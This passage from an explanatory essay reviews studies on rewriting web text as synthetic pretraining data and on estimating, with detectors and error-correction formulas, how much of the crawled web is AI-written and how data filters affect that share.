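Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared these choices one at a time. They generated over a trillion tokens and trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens each, usually half rewrites and half good web pages. They scored each model by its average over 12 benchmarks.

The rewriting prompt made the biggest difference. DCLM, a well-filtered web corpus, scored 13.8. With the same generator and the same kind of source pages, rewriting pages as maths problems raised this to 15.3, and rewriting them as tables gave 14.8. Encyclopedia-style rewrites scored 13.1, and extracting knowledge into textbook-like passages scored 11.8.

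Using a larger model to generate the text helped very little. With the maths prompt, text from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters scored 13.8, compared with 15.3 for the 1-billion version and 14.8 for the 27-billion version. The DatologyAI team found little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters. In the experiments by Kang and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rephrased text better than a 3-billion one, but the 70-billion version was worse than the 8-billion one for encyclopedia-style rewrites. The size beyond which larger generators stop helping depends on the prompt and the model family.

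A generator that follows instructions more reliably can produce worse training text. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 maths rewrites from each of two generators. Qwen 3 followed the instructions every time, but 115 of its outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 wrote complete solutions only 68 percent of the time, but its most common opening appeared three times, and the models trained on its text did better. They call Qwen 3's repetition "template collapse", and it happens within a single generation, without repeated training on earlier models' output.

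Their best mixtures contained 60 to 80 percent synthetic text, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile these numbers in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They fitted a scaling law that includes the share of rewritten text and the compute needed to produce it, and found that the best share depends on what the developer measures.

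| Study | What it measured | Best share of rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Loss on general text | About 30% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on general text | 32% in the largest runs |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on answers to quiz questions | Rises towards 77% |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Average of 12 benchmarks | 60–80% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Loss on maths and code | Reaches 100% |

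Many benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and many rewrites have the same format. A large share of rewrites can therefore keep improving benchmark scores after it stops improving the model's predictions of ordinary human writing. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar tradeoff among the benchmarks they averaged. Their synthetic formats improved factual knowledge and reading comprehension but did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense. Adding human web text restored much of the lost performance.

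### Where the improvement comes from

A sceptic could say that rephrasing only passes knowledge from a well-trained model to a new one. If so, it could help developers match the best existing models but not surpass them.

Some transfer of this kind clearly happens. Roberts and colleagues used SmolLM2 as the rewriter in their largest runs. It had trained on much better maths and code than their web pages contained, which probably explains why rewrites alone worked best for those subjects.

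But a model trained partly on rewrites can also predict some human text better than the model that wrote them. Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 22 billion parameters on data that included 32 percent rewrites by SmolLM2, using about a tenth of the computing power used to train SmolLM2. The new model predicted human text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, though its average loss was slightly higher, at 0.983 bits per byte compared with 0.972. A model of the same size trained only on web text had an average loss of 1.061.

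Their other experiment comes closer to a model learning from its own output. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text, then taught it to follow instructions using only 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. The rewriter then rewrote its own pretraining data, and they trained a new model of the same size on both the original pages and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model predicted general web text better than the best model trained on the original pages alone.

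The rewriter could add almost no outside knowledge, so the gain must come largely from the rewriting. A model that reads the same pages many times starts to memorise their wording. Rewrites present the same content in new words, so the model can keep learning from it for longer. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 to 71 percent as the training budget grew from the equivalent of 3 passes over the original data to 24.

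Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found the same benefit with a much smaller dataset. They started with 200 million tokens of web text and used an outside Llama model to rewrite each page up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites lowered a 300-million-parameter model's test loss on ordinary web pages from 3.55 to 3.41. Because the test pages were not rewrites, the model had not simply become better at predicting the rewrites' style. By their estimate, reaching the same loss with human text alone would have taken 1.48 times as much of that text.

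### Models trained on synthetic text alone

The French company PleIAs went further and left out web text entirely. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of nearly 80 billion synthetic tokens developed from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. The developers first used a leading model's output to train two helper models. One wrote varied questions about each passage, and the other answered them using the passage and a related one. Other parts of the corpus teach arithmetic, editing and creative writing.

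The team trained models with 56 million to 600 million parameters on this corpus, as well as a 13-billion-parameter model that uses only about 1 billion parameters at a time. They also trained two copies of the 600-million-parameter model on human text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. These copies needed extra training before they could answer multiple-choice questions, and the SYNTH model still beat them by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points on open-ended ones.

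This comparison favours SYNTH, because its corpus is full of questions, answers and reasoning, while the other models got only about 100 million tokens of extra training. Niklaus and colleagues got the opposite result with an earlier release of SYNTH, which scored 10.0 in their tests, compared with 13.8 for DCLM. The two teams used different models and benchmarks, and their results don't show which difference reversed the ranking.

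A narrow set of source articles also limits which subjects the models can describe accurately. Wikipedia supported 82 percent of the largest SYNTH model's checkable statements about subjects from those articles (its precision). On 600 subjects from outside the set, the model declined to answer 67 percent of the time, and its precision on the rest fell to 62 percent. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters at a time, declined only 7 percent of the time and kept a precision of 81 percent.

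SYNTH shows that a model can learn to write, answer and reason without training on any web page in its original form. It still depends on people, who wrote the Wikipedia articles and much of the text used to train the models that generated the synthetic text.

### From chosen text to contamination

These runs show that synthetic text is not inherently harmful. Models trained on mixtures containing a third or more of it have had lower average loss and better benchmark scores than models trained on the same amount of human text, and at some scales even generated textbooks helped. The presence of AI writing in a crawl is not by itself a reason to expect a worse model.

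The results of these runs also depended heavily on how the synthetic text was made and how much of it was used, and nobody makes those choices for the web as a whole. In the largest models of that comparison, RePro and WRAP rewrites had opposite effects, even though both methods can start from the same page: one raised the score and the other lowered it. People who publish a chatbot's answers haven't tested whether they make good training data. Many of these answers aren't based on an existing page, so they are more like the generated textbooks than the rephrased pages. The best share of textbooks in small runs was often below 5 percent, and a developer who doesn't know which web pages are synthetic can't set that share.

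Another difference is that the rephrasers mostly worked from human pages, while on the web a chatbot may summarise an article that another chatbot wrote. If each rewrite kept 61 percent of the facts, as WRAP did in the densest articles that Wang, Zhang and colleagues examined, three rewrites in a row would leave 23 percent. That estimate is probably too low, because the facts that survive one rewrite are the prominent ones, which the next is likely to keep. The facts lost would still be the obscure ones, though the original article may remain online for a later model to read.

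Few of these experiments test a second round. The self-rewriting experiment by Roberts and colleagues comes closest, but it stops after one cycle and keeps all the original pages. The team used only pages that Common Crawl archived before 2023, to limit AI text in their human data. Their results show what happens when a developer adds chosen synthetic text to a mostly uncontaminated crawl.

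## How much of the crawled web is written by AI

Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023, which keeps most AI text out of a training set but also excludes everything people have written since. Developers who want newer pages need to know how many of them a language model wrote. Estimates published since 2025 range from 10 to 74 percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

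The biggest difference is between the *stock share*, which is the AI-written fraction of all pages in a crawl, including old ones, and the *flow share*, which is the fraction among newly published pages. As AI writing spreads, the flow share rises first and the stock share follows more slowly. A developer who trains on a whole crawl gets the stock share, while one who adds only last year's pages to an old collection gets closer to the flow share in the added pages.

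### How detectors recognise AI text

Web pages rarely indicate who or what wrote them, so all these estimates depend on *detectors*, programs that predict whether a model wrote a passage. There are two main kinds.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and AI writing. The detection company Pangram trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters this way and released it for research as Open Pangram. Its training examples also included human text edited by AI. It scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated).

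Binoculars needs no labelled examples. Language models tend to pick probable words, so their text usually has low perplexity. Perplexity alone is a poor guide, because text on some subjects is harder to predict, whoever writes it. Binoculars therefore runs two related language models over the text and compares the text's perplexity with a "cross-perplexity", which measures how improbable one model's predictions are, on average, under the other. A low ratio of perplexity to cross-perplexity means that the words are more predictable than expected for the subject, which suggests AI authorship.

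This method can fail on text that the two models have memorised. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Binoculars-based system that labelled a website hosting the Bible as AI-written.

The two detectors also differ in how they treat mixed authorship. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested both on English text. Each caught about 72 percent of the fully AI-generated passages in a standard benchmark. On essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94 percent and Binoculars only 34 percent. A study's result therefore depends partly on whether its detector flags human drafts that a chatbot polished.

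### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's *sensitivity* is the fraction of AI-written pages that it flags. Its *specificity* is the fraction of human-written pages that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged pages include the AI pages it catches and the human pages it gets wrong:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

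true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The same share of flagged pages can correspond to very different amounts of AI text, depending on the detector's sensitivity, which is the fraction of AI-written pages it flags. Suppose a detector flags 12 percent of all pages and has a specificity of 0.98, meaning it wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written pages. If its sensitivity is 0.80, the true share of AI-written pages is 0.10 / 0.78, or about 13 percent. If its sensitivity is 0.50, the true share is 0.10 / 0.48, or about 21 percent.

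False positives matter most when AI text is rare. In an example from He and colleagues, 5 percent of sites are AI-written and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written ones. Even if the detector catches every AI-written site, about a sixth of the sites it flags are human-written.

A detector's false positive rate is fairly easy to measure, because almost any page it flags in a crawl from before 2022 is a false positive. The rate can be much higher on real pages than in benchmarks. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1 percent of human benchmark text, but it flagged 4.5 percent of old English-only web pages and 28.5 percent of old pages that combined English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them.

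Sensitivity is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of the web's AI text. Researchers have to generate their own or use benchmarks, and both go out of date. In 2025, He and colleagues' system recognised nearly all the sites they had made with Wix, a commercial website builder. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, the system missed all 67 new sites they made with it. It also missed every site they made with several recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector still identified all the new Wix sites, but He and colleagues estimate that running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars.

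### The share of all pages in a crawl

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough estimate of the stock share. They sampled 5.1 million pages, in all languages, from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They scored every page with Open Pangram, and also used Binoculars on pages containing English. They removed menus and other boilerplate, then counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. About 58 percent of the pages in the crawls met this minimum.

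They then fitted a statistical model that estimated the AI share and the detectors' error rates together, using the older crawls and labelled benchmarks. By their estimate, AI had generated or edited 23.6 percent of the eligible pages in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

| Group of pages, August 2026 | Estimated AI share |
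|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .org sites | 14.6% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |
| Most central domains | 11.6% |
| Least central domains | 27.5% |

A domain is central if many other well-linked domains link to it. Of six groups ranked by centrality, the most central includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, while the least central includes dog walkers, roofing contractors and personal sites. The two least central groups hold 70.5 percent of eligible pages and account for 78.8 percent of the growth in AI text since December 2021. Adjusting for language, length and type of domain barely changed the differences between more and less central domains.

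The AI share was 30.2 percent among pages with at least 300 words and 15.2 percent among those with under 150. Developers measure training data in tokens, and longer pages contribute more of them, so AI text probably makes up a larger share of tokens than of pages. The length comparison assumes that detectors catch the same fraction of AI text in short pages as in long ones.

The 95 percent interval around the overall estimate is only 22.9 to 24.4 percent, but the real uncertainty is larger. When more pages trigger a detector, either AI text has become more common or the detector has started making more mistakes on human text, perhaps because people now write more like chatbots. We can't tell which from the pages alone. Visokay and colleagues assumed that the error rates could shift once, after 2021. Variants of the model that kept this assumption gave 22.3 to 24.2 percent. A variant without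 the shift gave 27.7 percent and fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot where specificity (the share of human text correctly identified as human) could keep drifting, estimates of the final share of AI text ranged from 9 to 22 percent.

The overall estimate depends mainly on Open Pangram, because Binoculars provides little independent support. According to the model, Binoculars does barely better than chance on many web pages, and it flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged. Its weakness on edited text and on text from newer language models probably explains part of this.

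Some known errors push the estimate down. When one detector misses AI text, the other is more likely to miss it too, but the model wrongly treats the two misses as independent evidence of a human author. The share for pages without English is especially uncertain because Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of AI text in a multilingual benchmark. Estimates of that share ranged from 13 to 18 percent across the main variants.

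### Why Pew found only 10 percent

The Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, also used Open Pangram on pages from Common Crawl. Its study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 percent of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8 percent for English-only pages from the following month.

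The choice of pages explains much of the gap. Pew sampled English pages of any length, including many with little prose, such as home pages and lists of links. Its sample may also have included pages that combine English with another language, which have a lower AI share. The next table starts from the higher estimate and adds these pages back. It assumes that 58 percent of English pages have enough text, the same share as in the whole archive, and that none of the remaining pages contain AI text.

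| Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|
| English only, with enough text | 32.8% |
| English alone or with another language, with enough text | 27.6% |
| All pages containing English | 16.0% |
| Pew's count of flagged pages | 10% |

Pew also did not correct for detector errors. Open Pangram flagged about 1 percent of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, so its specificity there was roughly 0.99. With that specificity and the benchmark sensitivity of 0.72, the formula raises Pew's estimate from 10 percent to 12.7 percent. A lower sensitivity would raise the estimate further.

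The two teams also prepared the text differently. According to the methodology that Pew Research Center published with the essay, the detector read the body text that Common Crawl extracts. That text often includes menus and footers, which could make a page with an AI-written article look more human. Visokay and colleagues removed this material first.

The two teams also used different cut-offs. Pew counted any page that scored at least 0.2, a level chosen to match Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues chose theirs from benchmark text and flagged more than four times the share of old English-only pages that Pew did. Their model corrects for the extra false positives, but the same settings may also flag more text that was only lightly edited. Neither team tested how much each of these choices contributes.

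Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13 to 19 percent of all English pages if they skipped the text extraction. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10 percent, but 10 is below the range, so the calculation leaves a gap of at least 3 percentage points unexplained.

The higher estimate is more relevant to training data, because developers usually extract the main text and discard very short pages, as the Olmo team did. Pew's figure better describes what someone would find by opening random English pages from the crawl.

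### The share of new pages

Bestvater and colleagues also examined pages dated after ChatGPT's release. In the July 2026 crawl, about 35 percent of these showed signs of AI authorship. However, only 10 to 15 percent of Pew's pages carried any date, and dated pages are not a random sample of the web. If the dated pages were typical, a 35 percent share among pages published since ChatGPT's release and a 10 percent share overall would imply that only about a quarter of the pages in the crawl were published since then.

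Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also arrived at 35 percent in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, but for a different period. They sampled websites from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores copies of web pages, for each month from August 2022 to May 2025. They scored the longest paragraph in the oldest archived copy of each page, provided that paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words. By mid-2025, Pangram's commercial detector classified about 35 percent of the new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

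The agreement with Pew is partly a coincidence. Dolezal and colleagues measured the share among sites new in 2025, whereas Pew's figure covers pages dated from late 2022 to July 2026. Since AI writing was much rarer in 2023, Pew's figure for pages published in 2026 alone would probably be higher.

He and colleagues used a stricter criterion, counting a site only if most of its informational text was AI-written with little human input. Their system scores 15 pages per site with Binoculars and combines the scores to classify the whole site, so an error on a single page rarely changes the result. In tests, it wrongly labelled 0.12 percent of human sites as AI-dominated. Of 117,069 English-language sites that Common Crawl archived between 2020 and July 2026, it classified 7.3 percent as dominated by AI text.

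The study's more widely quoted figure, 20.9 percent, covers only the 2,839 sites whose earliest sampled page dates from 2026, so it is close to AI's share of newly added material. The share for the first half of 2025 was 25.0 percent. He and colleagues suspect that the drop reflects newer models whose text Binoculars can't recognise, and they treat all their figures as lower bounds.

Older sites can also add to the AI text on new sites by changing how they produce their pages. He et al. examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14 percent of them, the newer pages looked clearly more AI-written than the older ones. When the researchers shuffled the pages' dates at random, only about 1 percent of sites met the same standard.

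The highest of the careful estimates comes from the marketing firm Graphite. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, covers 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on each article and averaged the results. The share that was mostly AI-written reached 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's release and 48 percent after two years. It then stayed near 50 percent for five quarters, ending at 49.9 percent in early 2026.

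Graphite tested the detectors on articles from before ChatGPT and on articles it generated with three 2026-era models. Each detector flagged fewer than 2 percent of the older articles as AI-written and, on average, missed fewer than 2 percent of the generated ones. The generated articles were written entirely by AI, so the test doesn't show how well the detectors handle AI drafts that people later edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that using AI for outlining, drafting or editing blurs the boundary between human and AI writing that such counts depend on.

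Graphite's share is higher than the others mainly because Graphite counted only articles. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* attributes most of the gap with Pew to this choice, since people don't usually use AI to write forum and category pages.

### Where the 74 and 90 percent figures come from

*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025) reports a test by Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving a site's search ranking. Ahrefs ran its own detector on 900,000 English-language pages that its crawler first found in April 2025. The detector found at least some AI content on 74.2 percent of them, but classified only 2.5 percent as purely AI and 71.7 percent as a mixture of AI and human writing.

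A page could count towards the 74 percent even if the detector attributed only a small part of it to AI. Pages that were more than 40 percent AI made up either 28 or 39 percent of the total, depending on whether the published breakdown refers to the mixed pages or to all pages. Both figures are much closer to what Dolezal and colleagues found for the same period. Ahrefs published no error rates for the detector, which it was about to launch as a product, so even these lower figures are uncertain.

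The 90 percent figure is a forecast, and none of the measurements of text comes near it. *Facing Reality*, a 2022 report on deepfakes by Europol, the European Union's police agency, attributes to experts an estimate that "as much as 90 %" of online content "may be synthetically generated by 2026". Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* repeated the forecast in 2025 next to Graphite's first count of AI articles, but the two aren't directly comparable because the forecast covers synthetic media in general, including images, video and audio.

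### How the figures fit together

| Study | What it counted | What qualified as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Generated or substantially edited | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with enough text, all languages, August 2026 | Generated or edited | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | Generated or edited | 33% |
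| He and colleagues | English sites first seen in 2026 | Most of the site's prose | 21% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | Generated or assisted | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | Generated or substantially edited | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Most of the article | 50% |
| Law | New English pages, April 2025 | Any part of the page | 74% |

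The AI-written share of a crawl can keep rising for years after the share among new pages levels off, so Graphite's flat 50 percent doesn't necessarily conflict with the accelerating growth that Visokay and colleagues found. Suppose that new pages replace a quarter of a crawl every year and that half of the new pages are AI-written. A crawl that starts with no AI text would contain 12.5 percent after one year, 22 percent after two, 29 percent after three and 34 percent after four.

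In this example the growth slows each year, but the measured growth sped up. Unless detector errors created that acceleration, something besides a constant share of AI articles must be causing it. AI writing may still be spreading on product pages and other pages that Graphite excluded. Site owners may also be rewriting old pages, or Common Crawl may be collecting new pages faster.

The flow figures also make the lowest stock estimates less likely. In its extreme case, the drifting-specificity pilot puts the AI share at 9 percent of pages with enough text. That is hard to reconcile with commercial detectors, which find AI text in a third to a half of recent English sites and articles. A stock share of roughly a fifth to a quarter is more plausible, though part of it is human writing that a model only edited. These edited pages may resemble the rephrased text used in the deliberate pretraining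 runs more than text that a chatbot wrote from memory.

These measurements give rough values for the human share in the mathematical models described earlier. If half of new articles are AI-written, their human share is right at the threshold below which Amin and colleagues found that learning slows. The human share of all new pages is probably above that threshold, and including older human writing raises it further. The share in a developer's training data also depends on which pages pass the quality filters.

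### What AI text on the web is like

The effect on later models also depends on how AI pages differ from human ones. Dolezal and colleagues tested six common beliefs about these differences by checking whether each month's AI share correlated with a property of that month's pages.

| Property of the pages | Correlation with AI share | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | 0.47 | Yes |
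| Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | Yes |
| Share of checked claims that were false | −0.19 | No |
| Density of outbound links | −0.12 | No |
| Compressibility (a sign of repetitive text) | −0.02 | No |
| Similarity of style | 0.24 | No |

The team measured similarity of meaning with a program that represents each page as a list of numbers, with similar lists for pages about similar things. AI pages had an average similarity to one another of 0.070, which was 33 percent higher than the 0.053 for other pages. Both scores were low on a scale where identical pages score 1, so the AI pages still covered a wide range of subjects. The difference in tone was much larger, with an average positivity score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest.

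Part of both differences may come from who uses AI. In Common Crawl, He and colleagues found a clear financial incentive behind 80 percent of AI-dominated sites and 60 percent of other sites. Businesses tend to describe their services cheerfully and in similar terms, whether or not they use AI. Comparing human and AI pages on the same subjects would separate the effect of the model from that of the business, but Dolezal and colleagues compared all kinds of pages together.

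The absence of a link to factual errors is weak evidence, because AI pages could contain noticeably more errors than human ones without this test detecting it. A language model extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people looked for evidence for or against them. Each person checked claims from five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or an average of fewer than eight for each of the 33 months. A monthly error rate based on so few pages is very noisy, and with only 33 monthly points, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to count as significant.

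The result on style also needs caution, because the team measured it by how many three-character sequences two pages shared. Bestvater and colleagues instead counted specific habits of AI writing on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words. Words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 11.9 to 26.0, with most of the increase by early 2024. Phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Web writing has therefore become more uniform in at least some respects, even though the three-character comparison showed no significant change.

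A few site owners can add a great deal of AI-written text. He and colleagues found 18 AI-dominated sites that shared one advertising account and had over 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and attributed all its articles to a single fictitious author. In a random sample, each post is counted as a separate page, although these posts add far less variety to a training set than the same number of pages by different people.

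## Tests on real web corpora that contain AI text

The effect of AI text in a web crawl depends first on how much of it gets through the filters, which are all that developers control in this case. When they add synthetic text on purpose, they choose the generator, the prompt and the amount.

### From crawl share to training share

Developers discard most of what they crawl. The Olmo 3 team kept about 4 percent of its documents after applying simple filtering rules and deduplication. When developers discard this much, the share of AI text in the training set can differ greatly from its share in the crawl.

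Let s be the AI share of the crawl, and let r be the survival rate of AI pages divided by the survival rate of human pages. The surviving AI and human pages are then in the ratio s r to 1 − s, so

training share = s r / (s r + 1 − s)

The next table applies this formula to two corpora. The first is a crawl with the 24 percent AI share that Visokay and colleagues estimated for August 2026. The second pools many years of crawls and has an AI share of 1 percent.

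| Survival of AI pages relative to human pages (r) | Training share, latest crawl only | Training share, pooled crawls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 1% |
| 2 | 39% | 2% |
| 4 | 56% | 4% |

The 1 percent is a rough guess for a pool like Olmo 3's, which combines 104 Common Crawl releases up to the end of 2024. It assumes that 15 of those releases came after ChatGPT, that all releases are the same size, and that AI text made up 7 percent of the newer ones on average, which roughly fits the growth Visokay and colleagues measured. Pooling old crawls with new ones dilutes the AI text, so a developer who does this may have very little of it, even if filters strongly favour it.

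Removing duplicates across releases can undo some of this dilution, because a page that stays online for ten years appears in dozens of releases. In 2024 the AI company Hugging Face published FineWeb, a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl releases. The team first removed duplicates across all releases together, starting with the newest. This deleted more than 90 percent of the text in the oldest releases and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on the result hardly improved. Deduplicating each release separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models, so the team used that method. FineWeb can therefore contain many copies of the same old page. Because nearly all pages that old are human-written, a developer who keeps only one copy of each page will have a higher share of AI text.

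Repeating high-scoring pages can also raise the AI share of the training data. Suppose a developer deletes the lowest-scoring 40 percent of pages, uses the highest-scoring pages seven times and uses the rest once. Suppose also that the filter deletes 40 percent of both human and AI pages, but 5 percent of human pages and 10 percent of AI pages reach the top group. The average human page then appears 0.9 times in the training data, and the average AI page appears 1.2 times. Counting copies instead of pages, r is about 1.33, which raises an AI share of 24 percent in the crawl to 30 percent in the training data.

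### Whether filters favour AI text

Nobody appears to have published a value of r for a full pretraining pipeline. But there is indirect evidence about most of the steps, and much of it suggests that AI pages survive at least as well as human-written ones.

Length rules probably raise the AI share, because short pages are less often AI-written than long ones, as Visokay and colleagues found.

The simple quality rules don't keep AI text out. He and colleagues applied the rules of Dolma, an earlier dataset from the Allen Institute, before they looked for AI-dominated sites, so the sites they found had already passed. These rules drop lines that don't end in punctuation and reject pages with too much repetition, too few ordinary words or too many bullet points. Their counts also imply that 79 percent of English pages from 2014 with at least 200 tokens passed the rules, compared with 85 percent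 of such pages from 2020 to 2026. Tidy chatbot prose may explain part of the increase, but web pages changed in many other ways over those years.

Such rules can't check facts either. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested four public curation pipelines and concluded that the pipelines select documents by format without checking whether the content is correct.

Deduplication may help AI pages because it looks for shared wording. Hugging Face's method catches a pair of documents with probability

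1 − (1 − x⁸)¹⁴

where x is the similarity of their wording. It catches 98.8 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.85 and 77 percent of pairs with a similarity of 0.75. At 0.5, the formula gives only 5 percent. If a person copies an article to another site, the method will almost certainly find the copy. If a chatbot writes the same advice about boiling eggs twice in different words, both versions will probably stay.

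The quality classifier is the step most likely to favour AI prose directly. Many of the examples of good text that the Olmo team used to train its classifier were chatbot answers. DataComp-LM and IBM's GneissWeb dataset also use classifiers trained with synthetic documents among their positive examples.

Search models, like quality filters, learn from examples which passages to rank highly. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports a test of whether a search model called Contriever favoured human-written passages (a positive score) or AI-written ones (a negative score). Contriever scored +96.4 after training on human-written passages and −49.7 after training on an AI-written version of the same collection. A quality filter trained partly on chatbot answers may also shift towards favouring AI text, although its task is different and its training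 data usually includes human examples as well.

Other filters learn from an AI model's judgments. To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller dataset of educational pages, Hugging Face had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model score about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. It then trained a small classifier to imitate the scores and used it to discard 92 percent of FineWeb. If Llama scores AI prose too highly, the classifier could do the same. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that two Llama models strongly favoured AI-written summaries over human ones before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning reduced this preference, and human text reduced it most.

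Carefully made synthetic text also scores well with automatic raters. In *It's All Training*, the rating model Propella-1 scored the SYNTH corpus above several web datasets for educational value. But unlike most people who post chatbot text, the SYNTH team designed its corpus to teach.

Filters may remove some AI pages because of their subject. AI text is about five times as common on .com sites as on .edu sites, and a filter that looks for educational writing will reject many commercial pages, whether a person or a model wrote them. A classifier could therefore score the AI version of any given page higher than the human version and still lower the AI share of the whole crawl.

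Researchers could measure these two effects separately. To test their detector, He and colleagues took 1,172 human-written sites from 2014, had a language model briefly describe each page, and then had it write a new page body from the description alone. A developer could run both versions of such pages through a pipeline and count the survivors, which would give r for pages on the same subjects. For the web as a whole, a developer could estimate the AI share before and after filtering and use

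r = [share after / (1 − share after)] / [share before / (1 − share before)]

This would require estimating the detector's error rates separately before and after filtering, because filtering changes the kind of text the detector classifies.

### Models trained on successive crawls

Hugging Face noticed that some Common Crawl releases produced much better models than others. To compare the 96 releases, the team trained two models on each. Each model had about 1.8 billion parameters and trained on 27 billion tokens drawn at random from one release. For each release, the team averaged the benchmark scores of the last three saved versions of both models.

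The most recent crawls did well, and the FineWeb team at Hugging Face wondered whether AI text was part of the reason. They didn't trust any detector, so they counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly steady until early 2023, then rose steeply. The team concluded that AI text did not seem to harm the newest crawls drastically and might even have improved them. Hugging Face later wrote that the team had found "no degradation" from AI text on the web, which is a stronger claim than the original.

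This early test on ordinary web pages makes a large, immediate loss from the AI text of that time unlikely. It can't isolate the effect of that text, because crawls from different years also differ in the sites, events and kinds of pages they cover. Hugging Face looked for causes of the differences between releases, including changes in the most common web addresses, but found no conclusive explanation. If a crawl improved for other reasons, the improvement could hide some harm from AI text.

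The share of AI text was also small. The growth rates from Visokay and colleagues imply that about 7 percent of pages were AI-written or AI-edited in April 2024, when FineWeb's last releases appeared. Later crawls contain over three times as much.

The training runs were also small, and Hugging Face warned that its result might not hold for much larger ones. In the earlier regression example, deleting synthetic data helped only when data was plentiful.

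### Removing the text that a detector flags

Comparing versions of one corpus avoids the problem of comparing corpora from different years. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo did this with FineWeb, using a detector from the company UncovAI to find the AI text. They pretrained models on three versions of the data: one with the AI text, one without it, and one with the AI text but without some of the human text.

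The paper reports that the synthetic text seemed to make the model worse, and that a model trained on less data, all of it classified as human, did better. This tests the effect of web contamination directly by removing the synthetic text. The version with less human text is a sensible control, because if removing synthetic pages improves a model but removing human pages doesn't, a smaller dataset can't explain the improvement.

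The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, the model size or the detector's error rate, so the result can't show how much a developer would gain by removing AI text. The result also conflicts with Hugging Face's tentative suggestion that AI text might help, though the two tests answer different questions, since a crawl can be better than the previous year's and still contain pages worth deleting.

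The detector's mistakes could also explain some of the gain. Detectors tend to flag human pages that are formulaic or built from templates, and removing such pages could improve a model even if AI text did no harm. A researcher could check this by deleting the pages the detector flags in a crawl from before 2022. If that helped a model just as much, the gain would have little to do with AI authorship.

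A developer might instead try to judge whole batches of text. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a score based on three statistics: the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls from common to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. The score is the distance between the batch's statistics and those of human text from before chatbots:

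score = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the list of the batch's three statistics, μ is their average in the human text, and Σ describes how much they normally vary and how they vary together. Errors on individual documents partly cancel out in a batch.

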